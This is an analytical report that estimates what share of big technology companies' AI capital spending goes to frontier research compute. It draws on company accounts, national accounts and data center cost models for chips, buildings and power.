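# How much AI spending advances the capability frontier

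## What counts as spending that advances the AI frontier

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) pays for the chips, buildings, electricity and staff that companies need to build AI models and run them for users. Most of the money passes through a handful of large technology companies. Four of them, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, expect to spend $720–740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

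Investors and economists often treat such totals as a measure of how fast AI will improve. InvestorPlace's investment newsletter *The AI Acceleration Curve Just Went Vertical* points to $710 billion of planned spending, arguing that "cash doesn't lie". In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the investor dcahn imagines inferring the odds of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) from total data center spending, and finds those odds higher than scientists expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026) make the most careful inference of this kind in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They calculate that the investment expected through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7.

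Even that calculation is about what companies expect to earn. A company that builds data centers only to sell today's models to more customers adds as much to the total as one that builds them to train better models. So the totals don't show how much of the money pays for making models more capable.

### What the money buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. Alphabet, for instance, assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for its data centers, Fitzgerald reports. Running costs, such as electricity, wages and rent, are for things a company uses within the year.

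The same chip can appear under both headings. When Amazon buys it, the price is capex; when an AI lab rents it from Amazon, the rent is a running cost for the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. The owners are mostly hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale. The five biggest (the four above and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Much of the cost of research at OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore already included in the hyperscalers' capex, and adding the labs' rent to that capex counts the same chips twice.

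AI compute here means the processing capacity of chips built for AI work. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100e. The unit measures rated speed, which real workloads don't reach.

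Labs use this compute for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to get an answer. They run many smaller experiments to test which methods work before the final training run, which produces the released model. They also generate artificial training data and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

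The relevant distinction is between research compute (experiments, data generation and training) and serving (inference for customers and free users). This differs from the distinction between training and inference because research also uses inference. Labs run inference to generate artificial data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists largely of inference.

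Who counts as a frontier developer is less settled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions of frontier AI, some based on dangerous capabilities and others on training compute, and finds no agreed definition. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's compute estimates cover five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All are American, which Epoch AI attributes largely to its familiarity with the US industry. In principle its definition also covers the leading Chinese labs, so a count of five is somewhat low.

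Spending inside the large companies is also hard to classify. Google and Meta run big AI models to choose advertisements and videos, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tries to exclude that work but acknowledges that the separation is imprecise. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including or excluding the chips used for this can change the estimate for either lab by 10–25%, and the lab may be unable to reassign them to research.

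### From total spending to research

A chain of fractions leads from a headline total to research compute:

research spending = total capex × AI part × chip part × frontier developers' part × research part

Each fraction applies to the amount left after the previous one. The table shows an example starting with $100 billion. The percentages are round numbers made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

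| Step | Invented fraction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | | $100 billion |
| For AI, as against warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services | 80% | $80 billion |
| For chips and servers, as against buildings and power | 60% | $48 billion |
| For frontier developers' use | 40% | $19.2 billion |
| For research, as against serving | 50% | $9.6 billion |

The frontier research share is the product of the four fractions in the table. None of the fractions looks small, but less than a tenth of the money reaches the bottom row. Errors in the fractions also multiply, so if each were a fifth too high, the result would be about twice the true figure.

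The chip step can cover only the value of the research hardware, or it can also include the cost of the buildings and power that hardware needs. With the invented numbers, including those costs gives $16 billion. Either method is defensible, as long as the same one is used in every comparison.

Capex is measured in dollars, but the best evidence on who uses the chips is measured in H100e or electrical power. Converting a share of compute into a share of spending requires assuming that a dollar buys every user the same amount of compute, which may not be true. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet according to an OpenAI memo, it had roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's data center capacity by the end of that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may be cheaper, or that its capacity may have arrived late in the year.

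One can avoid part of this trouble by starting with the stock of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world will have 100 million H100e of AI compute by December 2027, then divides that among the companies that will use it. This skips the AI and chip steps and gives an answer in compute, which suits a question about research better than one about money.

The chain leaves out research that runs on chips outside its starting total. Wachter and Wachter count about $38 billion of capex in 2025 at xAI and four smaller cloud providers, none of which is included in the five hyperscalers' figures. The chain also leaves out most spending on researchers' salaries, because they are a running cost.

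### This year's spending and the stock of chips

Researchers work with the chips that are running today, most of which someone paid for in earlier years. The standard accounting rule, which Wachter and Wachter use for capital in general, is

next year's stock = (1 − depreciation rate) × this year's stock + new investment.

If a hypothetical stock of 200 units loses 20% of its value a year and its owner buys 100 new units every year, the stock grows to 260 after one year and 308 after two. It grows by 30% and then 18%, even though annual spending stays flat. Improving chips add to the effect, since the same money buys more compute each year. Holding capex flat would therefore not stop research from growing.

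AI spending takes time to become usable compute, because chips have to be installed and buildings take even longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use, about 16 million H100e were in use at that date; if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. On these assumptions, between a fifth and two-fifths of the compute sold by then was not yet in use.

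### The average dollar and the next dollar

A share of the existing compute stock averages over all past purchases, so it can differ considerably from the share of newly added compute. Epoch AI supposes, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world's stock triples. If the world starts with 100 units, its stock grows to 300 in a year, and the two labs' stock grows from 20 to 80. The labs therefore get 60 of the 200 new units, or 30%.

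Research's share of spending seems to have moved in the opposite direction, at least at OpenAI. By Denain and Wu's account, the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, out of a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion. In 2025 the bill was $16.3 billion, and roughly half of the compute, or about $8 billion, went to research. Research therefore received about $3 billion of the $9.5 billion increase, or about a third. This estimate is rough because the 2025 share is only given as "roughly half", but applying that average to the added spending would have overestimated how much went to research.

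The two effects largely offset each other, since 30% times a third and 20% times a half are both 10%. There is no reason to expect the same in other years or at other labs.

How a lab spent its last dollar does not prove how it would spend an unexpected one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. If that is right, buying a chip determines very little about how it will be used. The lab can shift it to serving customers when demand is strong, then back to research after a promising result.

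### A high level and fast growth

Showing that progress will speed up requires evidence that spending is growing, not just that the total is large. Strictly speaking, the growth rate itself must be rising. Spending that doubles every year grows very quickly, but at a steady rate.

Total AI spending can overstate the level of frontier research spending and still give the correct growth rate. If a tenth of the total goes to research, the total is ten times research spending. But if the share stays at a tenth, research spending grows as fast as the total, so a low share alone doesn't make the growth figures misleading. The growth rates differ only when the share changes. For example, if the total doubles while the share falls from 12% to 9%, research spending grows by 50%.

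A given percentage rise in research spending probably also brings a smaller percentage rise in the pace of discovery. The economist Li Gan models research speed as proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by about 30%. Gan assumes this relation rather than measuring it.

### Three readings of "advances the frontier"

On a narrow reading, only the final training runs count, since they produce the models that set new records. People often mean the cost of these runs when they ask what a model cost to train. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, or roughly 10%. At that rate, the $9.6 billion at the bottom of the invented chain would shrink to about $1 billion.

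A middle definition counts all research compute at frontier developers, including final training runs, experiments, data generation and models that are never released. A broad definition adds anything that speeds up research indirectly, such as serving customers, which brings in revenue that pays for the next cluster of chips. AI models also do part of the research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes this feedback in a scenario where research with the most advanced model is ten times as fast as with the first one, using the same compute.

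The narrow reading leaves out the experiments from which a lab learns what to put into the final run, and the final run could not happen without them. The broad reading has no natural limit. Advertising pays for Meta's research chips, so the machines that pick videos for Instagram would count, and by the same reasoning so would nearly all of the total. The middle reading has a boundary that outsiders can at least try to measure. From here on, "research" means the middle reading unless otherwise stated.

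The middle reading is also flawed because it includes safety research, which is meant to make models less likely to cause harm and need not make them more capable. Gan assumes a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. For that lab, the middle reading would overstate capability work by a tenth. The true error is hard to estimate because some safety work also improves capability.

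Published accounts also don't always separate research from serving in the same way. Gan reports that in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. That figure would include serving free users and the lab's own employees when they use its models for office work, so the research share could be well below 73%.

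## What company accounts show about AI capital spending

The first step in working out how much headline spending goes to research is to find total capex and the part of it that pays for AI. Large American companies publish their capex every quarter but not the AI part, so outsiders have to estimate it.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Their spending plans for the whole year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion by July. The top of that range fell to $740 billion in October because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion after other companies were late in delivering capacity to it.

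The table adds figures for 2025 from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, which makes them the weakest numbers here.

| Company | Third quarter 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Forecast for 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $220 billion | $131 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | $91 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | $170 billion | $88 billion |
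| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | $72 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion | $382 billion |

*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts Amazon's capital spending at $128 billion in 2025. The lower figure probably subtracts incentives and the proceeds of equipment sales, as Amazon does when it reports its cash flow.

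Microsoft's $88 billion is a bigger problem because it probably covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 rather than calendar 2025. A 30% rise to $45.2 billion means that Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If it spent at least as much in the fourth quarter, and if the first half of the year accounted for about half of the $88 billion, its total for the calendar year was around $115 billion. The four companies' total for 2025 would then be about $410 billion rather than $382 billion, and the middle of the 2026 forecast would be 78% above it rather than 91%.

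### Why published totals differ

Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from leases. A finance lease is a rental contract that amounts to buying something on credit, for instance because it runs for most of the asset's useful life. The company records the asset and a matching debt when the lease begins, although it has paid almost nothing yet. An operating lease is an ordinary rental, and the company records the rent as a running cost.

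Suppose a company takes $10 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease and repays $500 million of the debt each quarter. Three common measures of capex treat this differently:

- Cash capex is the money a company pays for property and equipment in the quarter. It never includes these servers. Alphabet reports this measure, and Amazon uses it for its forecast.
- Cash capex plus new finance leases includes the full $10 billion in the first quarter and nothing afterwards. Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases.
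- Cash capex plus repayments on finance leases includes $500 million in each of the 20 quarters. Meta uses this measure, as Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) notes.

The $720–740 billion total therefore adds up figures that don't measure quite the same thing. Sources can give different figures even for a single company. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives Amazon's third-quarter capex as $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion includes finance leases.

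Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its total capex in the third quarter, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Microsoft attributed the difference to a smaller share of finance leases and to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* avoids the inconsistency by taking cash payments and new finance leases directly from the companies' filings. On this measure, spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the investment company Vanguard, puts hyperscaler spending that year at $416 billion. Leases probably explain much of the difference.

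Totals for 2026 also depend on which companies and months they include. FactSet (2026) expected five companies to spend more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026, less than the October forecast for four companies. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a fiscal-year total can leave out the most recent quarters, when spending was highest. Vanguard's total for 2026 is $777 billion.

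### How much of it is for AI

The capex in company filings covers the whole business, as Poleg explains in *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow*, but commentators often treat all of it as AI spending. For example, The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for "AI capex" in 2026 had risen from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The July figure is roughly the total capex that the four largest spenders planned.

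None of the four companies puts a dollar figure on its AI capex. Their statements about it differ in how much they reveal.

Amazon's total includes the most spending on things other than AI. Its $220 billion plan includes robots and satellites, D'Innocenzio reports, and the company also has warehouses and a delivery network to maintain. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%. Fitzgerald puts the share above 73%, which doesn't match these figures. AWS isn't all AI either, since it also rents out ordinary servers for websites, databases and storage.

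Amazon's purchases of property and equipment in the 12 months to September were $94.8 billion higher than in the previous 12 months, and Amazon (2026) states that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". Its cash flow figures imply total purchases of about $211 billion over those 12 months. If "primarily" means more than half of the increase, AI received at least $47 billion, or 22% of the total. The real share is surely much higher, but Amazon's statement doesn't establish that.

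Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending was for technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. This is the strongest statement from any of the four companies, but it gives no percentage. Alphabet's AI also includes the systems that choose advertisements and videos.

Microsoft divides its capital spending by how long the assets last. About three-quarters of the third-quarter total went to short-lived assets. A year earlier, the share was half. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that these assets are mainly processors, including both the graphics chips that run AI models and the general-purpose chips found in every server. The short-lived share is therefore not the same as the AI share, and some of the long-lived assets are also for AI, because AI chips need buildings.

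Meta reports total capital spending without giving an AI share. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue, so it has less ordinary cloud business to separate out than Amazon or Microsoft. Its spending is still hard to break down because the same kinds of chips can train models or rank posts.

The growth in total spending gives a rough estimate of AI's share. Vanguard's figure for 2023, when the boom had barely begun, is $154 billion. If spending on everything except AI had stayed at that level, AI would account for 80% of the $777 billion in 2026. If other spending had grown by 15% a year, AI's share would be 70%. If a fifth of the 2023 spending was already for AI and the rest stayed flat, it would be 84%.

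Amazon's accounts suggest that AI made up at most 87% of the four companies' third-quarter capex. That figure counts all of AWS and everything the other three companies bought as AI, but nothing else at Amazon. Some of Amazon's other spending may also be for AI, but spending on ordinary servers and offices at all four companies should more than offset that. A range of 70–85% seems reasonable for 2026, so treating all capex as AI spending would overstate the AI total by a fifth to two-fifths.

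### Replacing old equipment

Some capital spending replaces worn-out or obsolete machines, which keeps capacity steady instead of increasing it. The closest measure of this in company accounts is depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's third-quarter depreciation at $8.4 billion. That was 16% of its capital spending, down from 23% a year earlier.

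Alphabet's net investment, which is capex minus depreciation, was $43 billion, up from $18 billion a year earlier. It grew by 134%, while capex grew by 114%. At Alphabet, at least, total capex overstates the amount of new capacity because it includes replacement, but it doesn't overstate the growth. This will change if spending levels off, because depreciation will keep rising for several years as the company writes off its recent purchases.

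### Who uses the capacity

Auditors check the companies' annual totals, so capex is among the most reliable figures available about the AI industry. But the accounts don't show who uses the equipment. For example, Amazon signed cloud agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Verizon and NATO during the quarter, and its capex figures don't separate servers by customer.

The companies also have different reasons for building. Klein (2026) points out in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that Amazon and Oracle focus on selling computing capacity to others, while Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also build for their own AI labs. Only the customers know how much of the capacity they rent goes to research.

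### What the four companies' total leaves out

Klein calculates that adding Oracle and SpaceX, which also build AI data centers, brings capex to an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter. The four companies' $210 billion a quarter is about $840 billion a year, so the other two add roughly $40 billion a quarter, allowing for some differences in definition.

There is no comparable total for Chinese companies or for smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Owners other than the five largest hyperscalers hold 29% of the world's AI compute, which gives an idea of how important these companies are. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share was only 63% in early 2024, so their compute grew about 13% more than the world's over the next seven quarters. Using hyperscalers to represent the whole industry therefore understates the level of investment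 and somewhat overstates its growth.

This year's capex also leaves out large lease and purchase commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, as well as $924 billion of commitments to buy equipment, energy and other things. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of these obligations run past 2031. Some will never be counted as capex because they are for energy or operating leases.

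Partnerships can have a similar effect. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and plans to rent the finished sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Its partners must provide about $33 billion, none of which is Meta's direct capex. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's own 20% will appear in its direct capex.

Alphabet also has AI hardware that it doesn't count as capex. It sells systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and records the unsold ones as inventory. It put $11 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, and has told investors that TPU system sales were one reason for the buildup.

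Frontier developers are also starting to build their own computing infrastructure. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic describes leasing data center sites, buying some computing equipment directly and arranging its own power supply. It expects its capex to "increase significantly". As developers spend more themselves, the four companies' total will leave out a growing amount of spending, particularly on frontier research.

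These omissions don't simply cancel out the non-AI spending, and adding the missing companies can cause new errors. If Microsoft takes a finance lease on servers that CoreWeave bought, for example, a total that includes both companies' capex counts the servers twice.

### Comparison with the national accounts

The US government's national accounts offer an independent check. They measure investment by all businesses in the country, using surveys and trade records as well as company accounts. Klein adds up investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center shells (the buildings without the machines inside). The total was 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

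US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so 2.5% is about $800 billion a year, or about $380 billion above the old average. This confirms that businesses are buying far more equipment than before, and that the rise in capex isn't just an effect of accounting choices.

The comparison also shows how little of the companies' total we can attribute to AI equipment in the US. The six companies' $1 trillion exceeds the $800 billion that all US businesses spent on these three categories. At least $200 billion a year must therefore have gone to sites abroad or to other assets, such as land, warehouses and satellites, unless the two sources record purchases at different times. The $800 billion also includes computers unrelated to AI, such as laptops in a bank.

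Klein finds that software investment has kept growing at about the same pace as before ChatGPT. The boom is in hardware and the buildings that house it.

Economists usually quote a much smaller number for AI's effect on the economy, because GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians count a server made in Taiwan as US investment and then subtract it as an import. James Hamilton explains in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment's net contribution was therefore modest. Menzie Chinn uses revised data in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) and finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

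Analysts cited in Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that computing and telecoms equipment made up 28% of US imports in the third quarter, and that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off GDP growth. GDP still grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The analysts link the surge in imports partly to a tariff due in December, so some of the equipment may have arrived early.

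The relevant figure for measuring research is AI investment before subtracting imports, because a lab can train a model just as well on an imported chip as on an American one.

Companies were adding equipment very quickly, but their spending rose even faster because prices were rising. Computers and related equipment had been getting cheaper for decades, but their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in this equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Such growth rates normally exclude price changes, so the dollar amount must have grown at a rate of about 55%, with higher prices accounting for more than a quarter of the increase. Microsoft likewise attributed part of its capex to the higher cost of memory and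 storage.

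## What cost estimates show about chips, buildings and power

Much of the money that companies spend on AI data centers pays for things other than chips. Company accounts break down this spending only roughly, so the better evidence comes from analysts' and engineers' estimates of what a typical AI data center costs to build. They usually quote the cost per gigawatt (GW) of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five data centers of at least 1 GW should come online during 2026.

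### The cost of one gigawatt

The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein starts from the cost of a rack, a cabinet that holds 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each rack costs about $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million is for compute hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year in running costs.

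The gap between the two estimates may come from different definitions of a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only the power that the computing equipment can draw. In its model, cooling and other overheads add 14%, so the whole site draws more than a gigawatt. Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 169 kilowatts each. By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, the equipment in a rack draws about 150 kilowatts. The difference is roughly what cooling and other overheads would need, so Bernstein is probably counting the power of the whole site. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate would be about $33 billion, slightly less than Bernstein's.

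Data centers with newer chips cost more per gigawatt. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt data center with Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after GB200 and related chips, to cost up to $47 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that such a site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. In 2025, Nvidia estimated $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein thought Nvidia had future chips in mind, and Foxconn's estimate makes that more plausible.

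| Estimate | Chips | Total per GW | Computing equipment | Everything else | Equipment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | GB200 | $35 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion | 58% |
| Epoch AI | GB200 | $38 billion | $24 billion | $14 billion | 63% |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin | $47 billion | $32 billion | $15 billion | 69% |

The splits for Bernstein and Foxconn follow from their rack prices. Epoch AI's split takes more work to derive because Epoch AI converts up-front costs into yearly charges, much like mortgage payments. The yearly charge per dollar of up-front cost is 24 cents for servers and networking and 13 cents for facilities, which last longer. Epoch AI's total is $8.5 billion a year, or $7.6 billion without running costs. Up-front costs of about $24 billion for servers and networking and about $14 billion for facilities produce that $7.6 billion.

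The three sources may divide costs between equipment and infrastructure differently, but their estimates for everything except equipment are close. More expensive equipment accounts for nearly all of the difference between Bernstein's total and Foxconn's.

The cost per gigawatt can rise without compute becoming more expensive, because newer equipment can provide more compute per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of GB200 equipment provides about 1.2 million H100e, compared with about 0.7 million for H100 equipment.

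### What each part costs

GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI work, account for about 39% of Bernstein's total, according to the blog Techflie (2025). That is about $14 billion per gigawatt, or $32,000 per chip. The price per chip is plausible, since Fortune (2026) gives a range starting at $25,000.

*Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an online compilation of industry figures, provides estimates for the building, which are rough because the source is secondhand. The property firm JLL estimates that a data center costs $11.3 million per megawatt, or $11.3 billion per gigawatt, without its AI equipment. Electrical systems make up 40–45% of construction costs, and the bare shell makes up about a seventh.

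| Part | Approximate cost per GW |
|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | $14 billion |
| Other server parts and networking | $6–7 billion |
| Power equipment | $4.5–5 billion |
| Liquid cooling | $3–4 billion |
| Building shell | $1.6 billion |
| Power generation, if the site needs its own | $2.4 billion |

These parts come from different sources and don't add up to any of the totals above. Networking probably accounts for about $3 billion of the second row, judging by Epoch AI's figures.

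Estimates differ partly because they cover different things. JLL also gives a figure of up to $25 million per megawatt for AI "fit-out", which probably includes the computers. Adding it to JLL's building cost gives $36 billion per gigawatt, about as much as an entire data center with its chips. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* instead treats the figure as the cost of denser wiring, liquid cooling and similar work. If it does include the computers, adding the cost of servers would count them twice.

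The estimates also differ on power generation. Epoch AI assumes that the site takes all its electricity from the grid, and says that generating power on site would probably raise the facility's cost. On-site generation costing $2.4 billion would add about 6% to Epoch AI's total.

The hardware estimates vary too. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the hardware for nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.6 million per rack. At that price, Bernstein's gigawatt would contain $15 billion of computing hardware rather than $20 billion, and its share of the total cost would fall to about half.

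### What companies disclose about the mix

Alphabet's figures match the cost models well. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of its planned 2026 capex is for servers and 40% for data centers and networking. Converge Digest gives the same split for the third quarter of 2025, so the server share held steady while quarterly spending more than doubled. If networking is 8% of the cost, as Epoch AI's figures imply, computing equipment, including networking, makes up about 68% of Alphabet's capex. But some of that equipment is ordinary servers, and Alphabet uses many chips of its own design, which may cost it less than Nvidia's.

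The share of Microsoft's capex going to short-lived assets, mainly processors, rose from half to about 66%, stayed there for at least two quarters, and then rose to 75%, 财联社 reports. When the rise began, in the third quarter of 2025, total capex was $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

Microsoft's spending on short-lived equipment nearly doubled over the year, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while its long-lived spending fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Its total capex grew by 30%, so judging the growth in its chip purchases from the total would have greatly underestimated it.

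One explanation is that a company has to put up a building before it can fill it with servers, so a wave of construction comes before a wave of chip purchases. Leasing may also have contributed. Microsoft (2026) took on $5.6 billion of finance leases in the second quarter, mainly for large data center sites. Switching to operating leases would take such sites out of capex and raise the short-lived share of capex, even though Microsoft would still use the same mix of chips and buildings.

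Microsoft also reported adding about a gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter, when its capex was $41 billion. That spending is close to the estimated cost of a gigawatt, but it only weakly supports the estimates, because much of it was for capacity that would open later and the new capacity serves ordinary cloud customers as well as AI.

Together, the cost models and disclosures suggest that computing equipment accounts for 55–70% of AI capex, and GPUs alone for about 40%.

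### How long the assets last

Equipment makes up a larger share of yearly costs than of up-front spending because it wears out or becomes obsolete sooner. In the simplest accounting method,

yearly depreciation = equipment cost ÷ equipment life + facility cost ÷ facility life.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity requires $24 billion of equipment and $14 billion of facilities. If the equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, it costs $4 billion a year. Facilities last much longer, and Microsoft expects 15 years or more from its long-lived assets. If the facilities last 20 years, they cost $0.7 billion a year. Equipment is 63% of the capex but, with these lifetimes, 85% of the depreciation. If the equipment lasts only five years, that share rises to 87%.

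Depreciation leaves out the cost of tying up money, which matters more for a building that takes decades to pay off. Epoch AI's yearly charges include a return for investors, and on that basis servers make up 60% of the total, networking about 8%, facilities about 21% and running costs the rest. These shares are a better guide to what a lab's rent pays for, because a landlord has to recover the cost of capital as well as the cost of the machines.

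These results depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's $8.5 billion a year would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. Electricity matters much less. Epoch AI assumes that it costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the equipment runs at 71% of its maximum power, which gives a bill of about $0.6 billion a year. Foxconn expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year, but it expects hardware depreciation to be six times that, or nearly $8 billion. For $32 billion of racks, that depreciation implies a life of only about four years.

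Depreciation lags behind spending when spending is rising quickly. Rijo reports that Alphabet's depreciation grew by 49% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as its capex. Depreciation is therefore a poor measure of how much new equipment a company is buying, but it is useful for working out what a year of computing costs.

### When higher prices buy no extra compute

If GPUs account for 39% of a data center's cost, a 20% rise in their price makes the whole project about 8% more expensive. A company that wants the same amount of compute then has to increase its capex by about 8% without any benefit to research, while one with a fixed budget gets about 7% less compute.

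Part of the price of a chip is the supplier's profit margin, and a buyer can avoid some of this by designing its own chips. Microsoft reports that its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware it otherwise uses in its data centers, which would mean the same performance for 23% less money. This is Microsoft's own figure, and the saving may also come from a design that suits its particular workloads.

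Suppliers of power equipment have raised their prices too. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, has increased its margins, and The Information reports that the company expects profits to grow further as it fills existing orders booked at higher prices.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory made up 63% of component costs for AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If the cost of the other components stayed the same, memory costs per chip rose by 57%. Newer chips carry more memory, which lets them run larger models, so higher prices account for only part of the increase. The H100e unit doesn't capture the added memory because it measures only arithmetic speed.

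According to 陆, higher memory and storage costs also contributed to the near-doubling of Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets. If Microsoft's equipment prices had risen by 13% over the year, for example, the quantity it bought would have grown by about 70%, still more than twice as fast as its total capex.

### Whether to count the buildings

Spending on buildings is necessary even when it is counted separately from chips, because chips can't run without power and cooling. The Information describes delays in installing water-cooling systems, connecting sites to the grid and getting local approval. When chips sit idle because no site is ready, a dollar spent on a substation may do more for research than another dollar spent on chips.

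That is the case for assigning research its share of the building's cost as well as the cost of the chips. If a lab used half the chips in the one-gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's estimate for research, research would account for $19 billion of the up-front cost, including $12 billion of equipment.

Buildings also outlast the chips inside them. Over 20 years, a facility could house three generations of equipment, each lasting six years. Replacing the equipment in the gigawatt site Epoch AI describes would cost $24 billion at today's prices, compared with $38 billion for a new site. Some of today's capex is therefore an investment in the research of the 2030s and 2040s, and counting all of it as current research spending would overstate the resources researchers have now.

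Data centers can't always be reused for newer hardware. Fortune reports that AI racks are so heavy that they need concrete slabs, whereas cloud-era data centers commonly have raised floors. Future chips could cause similar problems for the buildings going up now. Foxconn's figures imply about 280 kilowatts per Vera Rubin rack, two-thirds more than Bernstein's figure for GB200. A site with a gigawatt of power could still supply the new racks, but its owner might have to replace much of the cooling and wiring. The land and grid connection should keep their value longer.

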